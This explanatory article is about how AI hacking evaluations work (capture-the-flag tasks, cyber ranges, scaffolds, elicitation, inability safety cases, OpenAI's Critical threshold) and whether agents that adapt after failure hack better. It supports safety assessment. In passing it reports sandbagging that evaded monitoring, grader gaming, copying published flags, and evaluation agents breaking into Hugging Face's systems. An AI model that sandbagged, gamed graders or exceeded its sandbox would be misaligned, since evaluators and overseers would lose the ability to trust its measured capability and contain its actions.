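# Testing whether AI models that change approach after failure are better at hacking

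## How AI hacking tests work and how agents respond to failure

AI hacking tests measure how well a language model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Government institutes, AI developers and academic groups run these tests in closed environments, against machines set up for the purpose, to judge how dangerous a model could be if someone used it to do harm.

A language model by itself only produces text. Evaluators turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a command to run on a computer, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. The software that runs the loop is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, carries out the actions, controls how much of the earlier work the model is given at each step, and sets the rules for continuing or stopping.

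The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a fairly full description of one such set-up. Its agent worked on an isolated Linux machine with five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting answers. After each action, the scaffold sent the model the earlier messages, but not its private reasoning, and the model wrote the next message. If a message contained no action, the scaffold added a short prompt telling the model to continue.

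AI hacking tests usually use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which human security trainees also practise on. The evaluator hides a string of characters, called the flag, where an agent should be able to reach it only by exploiting a weakness in the target. The agent solves the task by recovering the flag.

A CTF task is self-contained, whereas a real attack on a company usually takes a long chain of steps. Evaluators imitate this chain with a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must move from machine to machine. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute started building its own ranges because CTF tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring a defender would have in place. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate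 network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges also allow partial credit. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step chain in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. As of July 2026 AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so finishing one was much easier than breaking into a defended company.

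### One attempt, from instruction to flag

The following attempt is invented but modeled on a sample instruction that AISI published. An evaluator sets up a small note-keeping website on one machine and gives the agent a second machine. The flag is in the administrator's private note. The instruction describes what a flag looks like, rules out logging in to the website's machine directly, and gives the location of a file containing the website's source code.

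The agent reads the code. The site checks who is asking before it shows a note, but an old export feature seems to skip part of that check. The agent sends the export feature a request for the administrator's note. The site rejects the request and reports in a one-line error that it could not read the format. A few actions later the agent sends a corrected request, the site returns the note, and the agent copies out the flag and submits it. The scaffold compares the submission with the right answer, finds a match and ends the attempt.

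The transcript is the full record of the attempt: the instruction, the model's messages, its actions and their results. Real transcripts are much longer than this story, each equivalent to dozens of pages according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

The scaffold also counts tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes, and it stops an attempt when the model has used up its token budget. Budgets vary widely. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of known CTF tasks, allowed 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions per attempt. AISI's agent had 2.5 million tokens and unlimited submissions, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports budgets of up to 100 million tokens for cyber ranges. Some evaluators limit turns or time instead. *RangeFactory* (2026), which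 describes a way to build cyber ranges in large numbers, stopped each agent after 300 turns or one hour.

### Four ways to go on after a failed step

The error from the first request shows that the website could not parse the request's format. The agent has therefore not yet tested the suspected weakness, which may well be there.

One agent sends the same request again. It gets the same error, adds a space, sends it a third time, and may continue like this until the budget runs out. This is repetition, which means trying a failed action again, unchanged or nearly so, when nothing relevant has changed. But if the site had failed to answer because it was restarting, sending the identical request a minute later would be sensible.

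Another agent abandons the export feature and starts guessing the administrator's password. After a few guesses it looks for other services on the machine, then returns to the source code with a new theory about the login page. The work is varied and looks busy, but nothing in the error suggested any of these steps. Undirected switching means changing approach after a failure without using what the failure showed.

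The agent in the original story instead went back to the source code to find out what format the export feature expects, and rewrote its request to match. This is adaptation, a change of approach that uses what the failure showed. The change was small here, but sometimes adaptation requires a larger one. If the error had shown that the export feature was switched off, adapting would have meant dropping the idea altogether, and refining the request would have been close to repetition. Adaptation also doesn't always succeed. The corrected request might have revealed that the export feature checks permissions after all, while a wild password guess might have worked by luck. If an evaluator labels every successful recovery as adaptation and every unsuccessful one as switching, the labels only duplicate the score.

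Finally, an agent can give up. It summarizes its progress, states that the task is impossible with the information provided, may ask the user for help, and then stops, even with most of its budget left.

Real agents do all of this. When AISI read its own transcripts, it found that some models looped, some vacillated and some gave up. A pass-or-fail score hides these differences. *RangeFactory* counts refusal, early stopping, a missed objective and an exhausted budget alike as failed attacks. That is a fair way to score an attack, but it gives the same zero to an agent that sent one request two hundred times and an agent that tested ten good ideas before running out of time.

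When a model repeats a failed action, the scaffold can be a large part of the cause. Most scaffolds copy the failed action and the error into the text that the model reads next, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption with six small models on simulated tool calls and on program repair. In every model, the record of the failure made the same action more likely. Across a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, 83% of the effect remained, due to the presence of the failed action's text. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and none of the tasks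 involved hacking. How far the effect carries over to the models that worry evaluators is an open question, but the result is a good reason not to assume that repetition in a transcript is a property of the model.

### What "non-persistent" means

An agent is non-persistent if it drops a failed action while still pursuing the goal. The term covers both the agent that rewrote its request and the one that switched to guessing passwords, because both dropped the failed request and kept trying for the flag. It does not cover the agent that gave up, although that is the one most people would call non-persistent.

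Teachers of human hackers ask students to be stubborn about the goal and flexible about the means. The U.S. Army's *Learning How to Try Harder*, an article on CTF training, discusses the "Try Harder" motto of the training company OffSec, which pairs resilience with "failing forward", or growing through setbacks. In its standing instructions, AISI similarly told its agent to be tenacious and creative.

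In computer security, persistence has an unrelated technical meaning, which is keeping access to a compromised machine, for example after it restarts. An agent that readily drops failed actions may be very good or very bad at keeping access.

The word can also suggest memory that lasts from one attempt to the next, which most of these tests don't provide. In *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark of practical exploitation, the scaffold writes the outcome of every action into the agent's memory before the next action, but the attempts are independent. *RangeFactory* also starts each run from a fresh context. The agent attacking the notes website can therefore learn from a rejected request within an attempt. If that attempt fails, the agent may well send the same bad request in the next one, but this isn't repetition as defined above, because the agent starts the new attempt with no record of the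 error.

### From single attempts to a score

Models behave somewhat randomly, so evaluators usually run several attempts at each task. They commonly report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate attempts. AISI ran ten attempts per task in the set-up described above, and *PACEbench* allowed up to five. *RangeFactory* ran one, which gives pass@1, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot estimate how much the result would vary between attempts.

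The number of attempts has an awkward relation to recovery from failure. If an agent has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one solve in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 10% and k is ten, that comes to about 65%. An agent that never recovers from a bad first idea can therefore still get a fairly good pass@10 score, provided its first ideas vary enough between attempts. By restarting the agent, the evaluator in effect changes the approach for it. *PACEbench* used a sampling setting that adds randomness to the model's output to encourage varied strategies. At pass@1 the agent gets no restart, so if it meets an obstacle, it has to recover within the attempt or fail the task.

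The score also depends on how hard the evaluator works to bring out the model's abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this work capability elicitation. It is done after training and includes writing better prompts, adding tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and building a stronger scaffold. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If a test skips this work, the model scores below what a determined user could get from it, which is called under-elicitation. Evaluators sometimes accept this knowingly. For its narrow tasks, AISI keeps a simple scaffold and a low token limit so that it can compare models over time, and it states that the results understate what the models can do.

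### Why a new model might score higher

If a newer model solves the notes-website task that an older model failed, at least four different things could have happened, so the result alone doesn't show that the newer model is a better hacker.

The newer model may have more security knowledge, which lets it recognise the export feature and send a request in the format such features require on the first try. It never gets the error, so its response to failure doesn't affect the result.

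A newer model may recover from failure better than an older one. For example, both might send the same faulty request and get the same error, but the older model repeats the request until its budget runs out, while the newer one goes back to the source code.

The test may have become easier because the evaluator rewrote the prompt, added a tool or raised the token budget. AISI found that raising the token budget helps newer models more than older ones. *When Agents Fail* (2026) pairs models with different scaffolds on matched tasks, which range from editing code to handling service requests over many turns, to see whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. A success may also be due to either one.

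An agent may also solve a challenge without using the skill being tested. A flag from a public competition may appear in a solution posted online, and a model can recall it from training or look it up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) used software to separate real exploitation from such shortcuts in 1,435 attempts by six frontier models on 240 challenges. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its test logs and found both solution contamination, where the answer reaches the agent by an improper route, and grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task as intended.

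Evaluators need to allow for the other causes when estimating how much of a rise in measured hacking skill comes from better recovery. AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, illustrates how hard these causes can be to separate. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI reported that the successful agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned across systems, behaviour it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

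That sounds a lot like adaptation, but the same runs also drew on knowledge of protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended, though it probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range. Knowledge and recovery from failure both remain possible explanations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying only that the new models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities".

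Knowledge and recovery are also hard to separate in principle, because an agent can only use a failure that it understands. On the notes website, the format error helps a model that knows what the error implies and where in the source code to look for the correct format. A model without that knowledge may try just as hard to learn from the error, learn nothing, and leave a transcript that looks like undirected switching.

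## Why the response to failure matters when judging offensive capability

Developers and governments use hacking tests to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. They want to know what an attacker could do with the model later, with different software, more money and other targets. An agent's response to failure is relevant to that question in at least four ways.

### Low scores that an attacker could raise cheaply

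Suppose two models fail the notes-website task. One repeats its malformed request until the budget runs out, and the other lacks the expertise to identify what kind of weakness to look for. The first failure is less reassuring because an attacker might fix the looping with a better scaffold or by starting again, while missing expertise is harder to supply.

In its guidelines for bringing out a model's general autonomous abilities, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, distinguished "spurious" failures, which a little extra training or work on the scaffold should remove, from "real" ones. It classed repetitive behaviour as spurious and lack of expertise as real. Evaluators could fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, work around it and continue from that point, or even count the attempt as a success.

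Restarting can be very cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a cyber-range attempt of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download and modify. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a low-skilled attacker with a total budget of up to $1,000, which would buy 11 attempts with Opus or more than 800 with DeepSeek. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts and over a 99.9% chance in 800. But DeepSeek's model is weaker, and restarting won't help if its chance of success on each attempt is zero.

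Looping isn't always easy to fix either. An agent may repeat a request because it has trouble using information from earlier in the context, which METR counted among the real failures. METR classed giving up on an approach too easily, and pursuing an unpromising one for too long, as "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. A rule to abandon any idea after two errors would end the loop on the notes website, but it might also make a better agent drop the export feature just before finding the right format.

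METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, it also warned that treating real failures as spurious could overstate a model's capability. The safer course is to try the fix and see whether the score rises.

Knowledge is sometimes easy to supply. A few general facts fit in a prompt, and an agent with web access can look things up. At the other extreme, Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train a model on.

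### Attacks without a skilled operator

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a human researcher who uses an agent to look for software flaws typically contributes ideas, points the agent at a familiar part of the target and keeps it out of dead ends. If a model can get out of dead ends by itself, an attacker needs less skill and can run more agents at once. Recovering from failure therefore matters for thresholds that concern autonomous attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, includes the words "without human intervention" in its highest cyber threshold.

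How much a model's response to failure matters depends on what the human operator was contributing. METR counts a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. Anyone can see that an agent has sent the same request forty times, so a model that breaks out of such loops itself replaces fairly cheap labour. Deciding whether a partly working attack is worth another ten hours takes an expert, so a model that makes such decisions well removes a much bigger obstacle.

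Evaluators can measure the difference by limiting how much help the model gets. Goemans and colleagues describe tests in which a person may add prompts or adjust the scaffold, and the evaluator varies this help to find the least that the model needs to succeed.

### When failed actions have a cost

On a defended network, a failed action can raise an alarm, lock an account or crash the service the agent was trying to use. A test that doesn't penalize these outcomes, such as AISI's earlier ranges, may overstate skill. For that reason, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* left open whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI's research on those earlier ranges counted alerts but left them out of the overall scores.

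A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If defenders notice each failed action with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that n failures all go unnoticed is

(1 − q)^n.

If the chance that defenders notice a given failure (q) is 2%, an agent that fails 5 times before reaching its goal has about a 90% chance of staying unnoticed, while one that fails 200 times has less than a 2% chance. Both get full marks on a range where failures have no consequences. Restarting is also much less useful when defenders are watching, because each new attempt gives them more to notice.

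However, real alarms are not independent. Monitoring software may group two hundred identical errors into one alert, and an agent that intelligently probes ten different services may stand out more than one that keeps repeating the same attempt on one service. An agent might also behave more quietly if it were told that alerts counted. And an attacker looking for a flaw in a web browser can practise on a private copy, where failure only uses up time and money. The argument is therefore much stronger for breaking into networks than for developing attacks in advance.

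Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that avoiding defences is a separate skill. OpenAI reports that, in one set of Irregular's challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion. AISI has since added security controls in its Zero Energy range.

### When no attack path is known

Whoever writes a CTF task normally knows at least one solution, and a model that has memorized similar tasks may be able to reach the flag by following a familiar procedure. When nobody knows a way into a target, the familiar procedure eventually stops working and the agent has to learn from what it tries. OpenAI's framework treats novel operations as generally the most serious cyber threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. They are also the hardest to test for. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators may be unable to foresee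 novel attacks and design tasks for them, and suggest monitoring for such attacks after release.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it was given, then recovered largely by recalling a different published flaw and using that instead.

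OpenAI then assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still fully exploited them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Those results can't be due to recall of the particular flaws, but they might still be due to knowledge, because a model that understands how this kind of software usually breaks can apply that to a new case. Astra also used far fewer output tokens than Sol, which is at least as consistent with making fewer mistakes as with recovering better from them. Broad search can also substitute for recovery. If many agents start from different ideas, one may succeed even though none of them learns much from failure. Recovery probably matters more on unfamiliar targets, but success on them doesn't prove that recovery was the cause.

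### Is the success rate enough?

One could object that how an agent succeeds doesn't matter. The owner of a hacked system suffers the same loss whether the agent reasoned carefully or got lucky on its two-hundredth try. If risk depends on outcomes, evaluators should report how often the model succeeds and leave its reasoning to people who study how models think.

Evaluators can't test every target, scaffold and budget that an attacker might use, so they have to predict the rest from a small sample. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, failed to complete AISI's industrial control range, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The failure therefore gave little evidence of its industrial skills, though someone who saw only the success rate could have concluded that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

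A defender of the objection could answer that evaluators should just run more tests. AISI plots completed steps against tokens used, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Evaluators could use that trend to predict performance at larger token budgets without any theory of how the model recovers from failure.

Such curves are less helpful once they flatten. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step range and then stalled. AISI wrote that the curves couldn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An attacker might fix a planning problem with a better scaffold, but a missing skill could be harder to overcome.

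Evidence about a model's process is useful if it predicts performance on new targets and budgets better than scores alone do. METR's categories are untested, so they don't establish that it does. Until someone tests this, evidence about process is a reason to interpret failures carefully, but a poor reason to discount successes, including break-ins achieved by clumsy repetition.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

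The *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it.

A model can reach the higher level, Critical, in either of two ways:

- With no human help, it finds flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
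- It devises and carries out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

Critical models also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Both conditions leave the model to deal with failures by itself, although neither mentions recovery from failure.

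OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, it placed Astra at the Critical level, the first time it had done so for any model (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The most direct evidence of autonomy came from tests against a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or influence the research direction. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (agents working under it). It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system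 attack took no more than 12 hours in total.

These results are impressive, but they fall short of the threshold's wording. Two targets are not "many", and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular tested without public internet access, and it and OpenAI may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI withheld the details of its successful attacks to protect users, so outsiders can't see how Astra dealt with failures during those 29 hours. Still, OpenAI had a good reason not to wait for more proof. It treats its evaluations as a lower bound on Astra's capability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could improve the results.

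OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, while OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, restarting one on August 28. It released Astra in September with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. The threshold may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

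### What AISI's template requires before a low score can reassure

The developer of a weaker model may want to argue that the model can't help attackers enough to matter. Goemans and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a template for such an "inability argument". The developer first picks the easiest ways the model might enable serious harm. One example is helping a person with some technical background but little security knowledge to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as someone with one to three years' professional experience. The developer then chooses CTF tasks to represent that work, estimates how well people at each skill level would do on them, and shows that the model scores below the relevant estimate.

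The developer must also show that a better test set-up would not have changed the answer. The effort required by the template depends on what the attacker in question could foreseeably manage. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. Under the most demanding standard, the developer must use the best available prompts, tools, scaffolds and additional training, and keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until the evaluators see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then examine the documentation and the transcripts of individual attempts. A developer whose transcripts were full of identical requests would struggle to pass this review without first trying to fix the repetition.

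Reviewers also have to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the model often evaded monitoring, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but that assessment is now out of date. Apparent incompetence in a transcript, including a failure to learn from errors, is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

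Even thorough elicitation can miss techniques that attackers keep secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the capability thresholds conservatively. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, and that developers of more capable models will also need to rely on safeguards. It is hard to specify how far confidence should fall, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found it challenging to express confidence as a number when applying a formal assurance method to a cyber inability argument.

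## Choosing prompts, tools and memory

When an agent keeps repeating a failed request, an evaluator can change the scaffold and run the test again. If the score rises, the first test probably understated the model's ability. But the evaluator has seen where the agent got stuck, and may have done part of its work for it. The effect of a change also depends on the model.

### One change of tools, two models

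Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 professional-level CTF tasks and tried several scaffolds on them. In the basic version, each reply from the agent contained a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log of past work and a command. The other versions used the command alone, a terminal session that stayed open between commands, or web search. Agents had three attempts at each task and 15 steps per attempt. The two strongest models solved these shares of the tasks at least once:

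| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Command only | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Open terminal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% |

One task is worth 2.5 points, so Sonnet solved one more task with the open terminal and GPT-4o solved three fewer. Chance could explain some of that. When the researchers broke the tasks into guided steps, Sonnet solved four more with the open terminal and GPT-4o solved one fewer, so both models' results changed in the same direction as before. Zhang and colleagues suggested that richer tools let a model do more but are harder to use. An evaluator who chose the open terminal because it suited Sonnet would have under-elicited GPT-4o.

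The scaffold also kept only the original prompt and the last three exchanges in the agent's memory. If the agent didn't copy a failed command into its log, it had no record of that command four steps later. The memory limit may therefore explain some of the repetition in those transcripts.

According to hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on Cybench at pass@1, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark saturated. A better scaffold can't raise a perfect score, so evaluators need harder tasks to compare scaffolds on these models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on specialised cyber models, still includes Cybench among its tests, but with no turn limit and a context window of about 262,000 tokens. The scaffold automatically condenses the context when the window is 90% full.

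### How each choice affects repetition

The easiest change to make is adding an instruction to the prompt. Telling the agent to keep trying mainly stops it from giving up, and if it has no new ideas, it may use the extra time to repeat itself. Telling it to write a new plan after repeated errors should break loops, but it can comply by switching approaches without a reason for choosing the new one.

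*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several government institutes tested prompts on two openly available models, labelled E and F. The models attempted Cybench and InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. Two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning had no significant effect on success. With one of them, Model F gave up in about 30–33% of its failed runs instead of about 40%, but its InterCode score fell from 56.5% to 55.6%. Neither prompt directly told the models to persist or replan, so this is only weak evidence about such instructions.

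More variety doesn't necessarily help either. When the institutes raised Model E's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages on InterCode rose by 142%, but the average score fell by 39%.

An agent can't learn from an error it never sees. Scaffolds often cut long outputs. If the notes website returned its format error at the end of a long page, the agent might see only the top and reasonably resend the request. In the joint exercise, the scaffold cut 7.4% of the outputs from Model E's Python tool and 1.7% of Model F's. Showing the full error may not end repetition, since the repetition in Gumaan's small models came mostly from the text of the failed action itself. An evaluator can also give too much help, because a scaffold that turns a raw error into advice about which file to read does the diagnosis for the agent.

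Interactive tools remove a different cause of repetition. Some programs wait for input, and an agent that can only run one complete command at a time may start such a program repeatedly. An open terminal solves this but makes identical actions harder to interpret. In Seah and colleagues' example of repetition, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. This looks like a move in a text game, where going north three times may be sensible.

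Removing a tool can make agents use far more tokens even when it has little effect on their success rate. In the joint exercise, disabling the command-line or Python tool had no significant effect on success, because the agents found ways to run one through the other. But without the Python tool, token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so scores could have fallen under a tight token budget. The agents also sometimes kept trying to call the missing tools, because the evaluators' prompt still mentioned them.

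An agent with web search can stop repeating itself without recovering from failure, because it can look up the answer. When *CTFusion* (2026) added a search tool to an existing agent, the agent frequently found published solutions to the tasks and sometimes copied the flags from them.

A summary of past failures can replace the failed actions in the agent's context while keeping what the agent learned from them. However, the summary could record the wrong lesson. If the agent on the notes website learns only that its request had the wrong format but records that the export feature is secure, it may never try that feature again.

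A second model can act as a critic and point out, for example, that the agent has sent the same request five times. If the critic has more security knowledge than the agent, it may also suggest the next attack, and the score then measures the two models together. A critic with access to the official solution may reveal the answer. *CTFExplorer* (2026) avoids this risk by comparing the agent's reasoning with a reference solution only after the session ends.

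A forced restart clears the agent's context after a set number of failures. This removes the text that makes repetition more likely, along with anything useful the agent had learned. If the scaffold clears the context but doesn't reset the target, the agent may find an account locked and not know why. As with repeated attempts, success after a restart is poor evidence that the agent could have recovered on its own.

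Developers can also train a model on its past attempts, usually the successful ones. In the joint exercise, successful runs averaged 28 messages and failed runs 133. A training set of successes may therefore contain few long recoveries, and the model may learn to take better first steps instead. It may also learn the specifics of the test, since *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that researchers use CTF environments both to evaluate agents and to train them.

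### AISI's elicitation protocol

AISI's Science of Evaluations team wrote its protocol, a checklist for elicitation experiments, because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often transferred poorly between models and tasks.

Researchers first establish a baseline, such as the model's score with the existing scaffold, so they can tell whether a new prompt or tool helped. They also choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. Before the evaluator spends the full budget on testing a new instruction, a small pilot on the notes website might reveal that the scaffold still cuts off the error message.

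The protocol also requires researchers to avoid data leakage and to allow for differences between development and test tasks. To separate the two, evaluators following the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) explore freely on two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the tasks and compute the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at until tuning is over. The document formally excludes agent evaluations but says many of its practices apply to them.

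This separation leaves few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. A 40-task benchmark would leave 8 to 12, so a single task would change the score by 8 to 12 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the absolute number of tasks.

AISI's researchers then look for egregious failures and fix them. The joint exercise had several. In one InterCode task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable model might have found. Even so, an evaluator should fix such faults before blaming an agent for repeating itself, and then rerun the baseline with the same fixes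 so that gains from a corrected filename aren't attributed to the new prompt.

AISI reports negative results too, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Reporting them also helps readers judge the final score, because a score from the best of two scaffolds is stronger evidence than the same score from the best of fifty. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final one.

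How far to take elicitation depends on the attacker, as in the template for inability arguments. AISI considers how well different malicious actors could apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they have.

The protocol can't settle every decision about elicitation. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms, and these probably include deciding whether an agent's loop is an egregious failure that should be fixed or a weakness that should be measured.

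### What an attacker could do for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing a fixed agent misses the ways an attacker could improve it. In the paper's threat model, the attacker has limited computing power and may change the model, the scaffold or the way the agent runs. The attacker gets no outside help, such as expert advice or a stronger model, so that any improvement comes from the model itself. Feedback comes only from the target, where success is usually obvious because the attacker gains access or finds the hidden data.

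Much depends on whether the attacker can try again from the same starting point. On a stateful target, earlier actions have lasting effects, as when a login page locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt at a stateful target. On a non-stateful target, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can reset everything or use identical copies. The notes website is non-stateful in a test environment, but could be stateful if a company ran it with account lockouts. The distinction is less clear when an attacker can study a live target and build a copy to practise on.

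The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a downloadable model that is now old, in an existing CTF scaffold. They removed the scaffold's tool for giving up, to encourage the agent to keep working. Their main benchmark came from InterCode, whose tasks come from a high-school competition. After dropping ten unsolvable tasks, they used 54 for development and 36 for testing. They tried five methods:

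- Repeated attempts, each with an empty memory, raised the success rate, but each extra attempt added less than the one before. This requires a non-stateful target.
- More rounds of action within each attempt also helped, up to a point. The agent often got stuck sending the same command, and its context could fill up.
- In prompt refinement, the model read its latest failed attempt and its earlier refinements, then wrote an addition to the prompt for the next attempt. This also requires a non-stateful target. It beat plain repeated attempts at the cost of one extra model call each time.
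- For self-training, the researchers collected 33 successful transcripts from the development tasks and trained the model on them. After five passes through this data, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts.
- In workflow refinement, the model proposed new scaffolds based on how earlier ones had scored on the development tasks. It found better ones, though the results were noisy.

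After ten passes of self-training, the model did better on the development tasks with one attempt, but its solutions became less varied and its scores with many attempts were lower. An evaluator who reported only pass@1 would have missed both declines.

An attacker who spent under $36 on eight hours of one H100, a data-centre chip, could improve performance by more than 40% over the baseline, from 58% to above 81%. Prompt refinement showed the most potential.

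That figure overstates how much the agent itself improved. The 58% counts success in a single attempt, while the results for non-stateful targets count success in any of several attempts. Wei and colleagues also chose each method's best result using scores on the test tasks, which favours lucky results. Comparing prompt refinement with plain repeated attempts gives better evidence about learning from failure, because both methods get more than one try. However, the source of the improvement hardly matters to an attacker whose target can be reset.

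At this budget, the risk was lower for stateful targets. Self-training and workflow refinement can prepare an agent before its one attempt, but these methods require practice tasks and a lot of computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore recommended assessing stateful and non-stateful targets separately.

### A scaffold that rewrites itself

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates reading a failed attempt and repairing the scaffold. The system starts with a simple agent and one target. If the agent fails, a language model condenses the transcript ten steps at a time, keeping every action word for word. It then lists the confirmed facts, ranks the agent's weaknesses and proposes competing explanations for what blocked the agent, each with evidence that would rule it out. It also scores the agent's progress from 0 to 100 to help choose which versions to develop further.

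The system can then rewrite four parts of the scaffold: the agent's general strategy, its rules for using the environment, the software that filters command output, and a library of specialist notes. It never changes the underlying model's weights. It creates several versions of the most promising agents, in case the first diagnosis is wrong. On the notes website, one version might get a rule about checking input formats and another a filter that shows errors in full. The system stops when a version succeeds or after at most 16 attempts.

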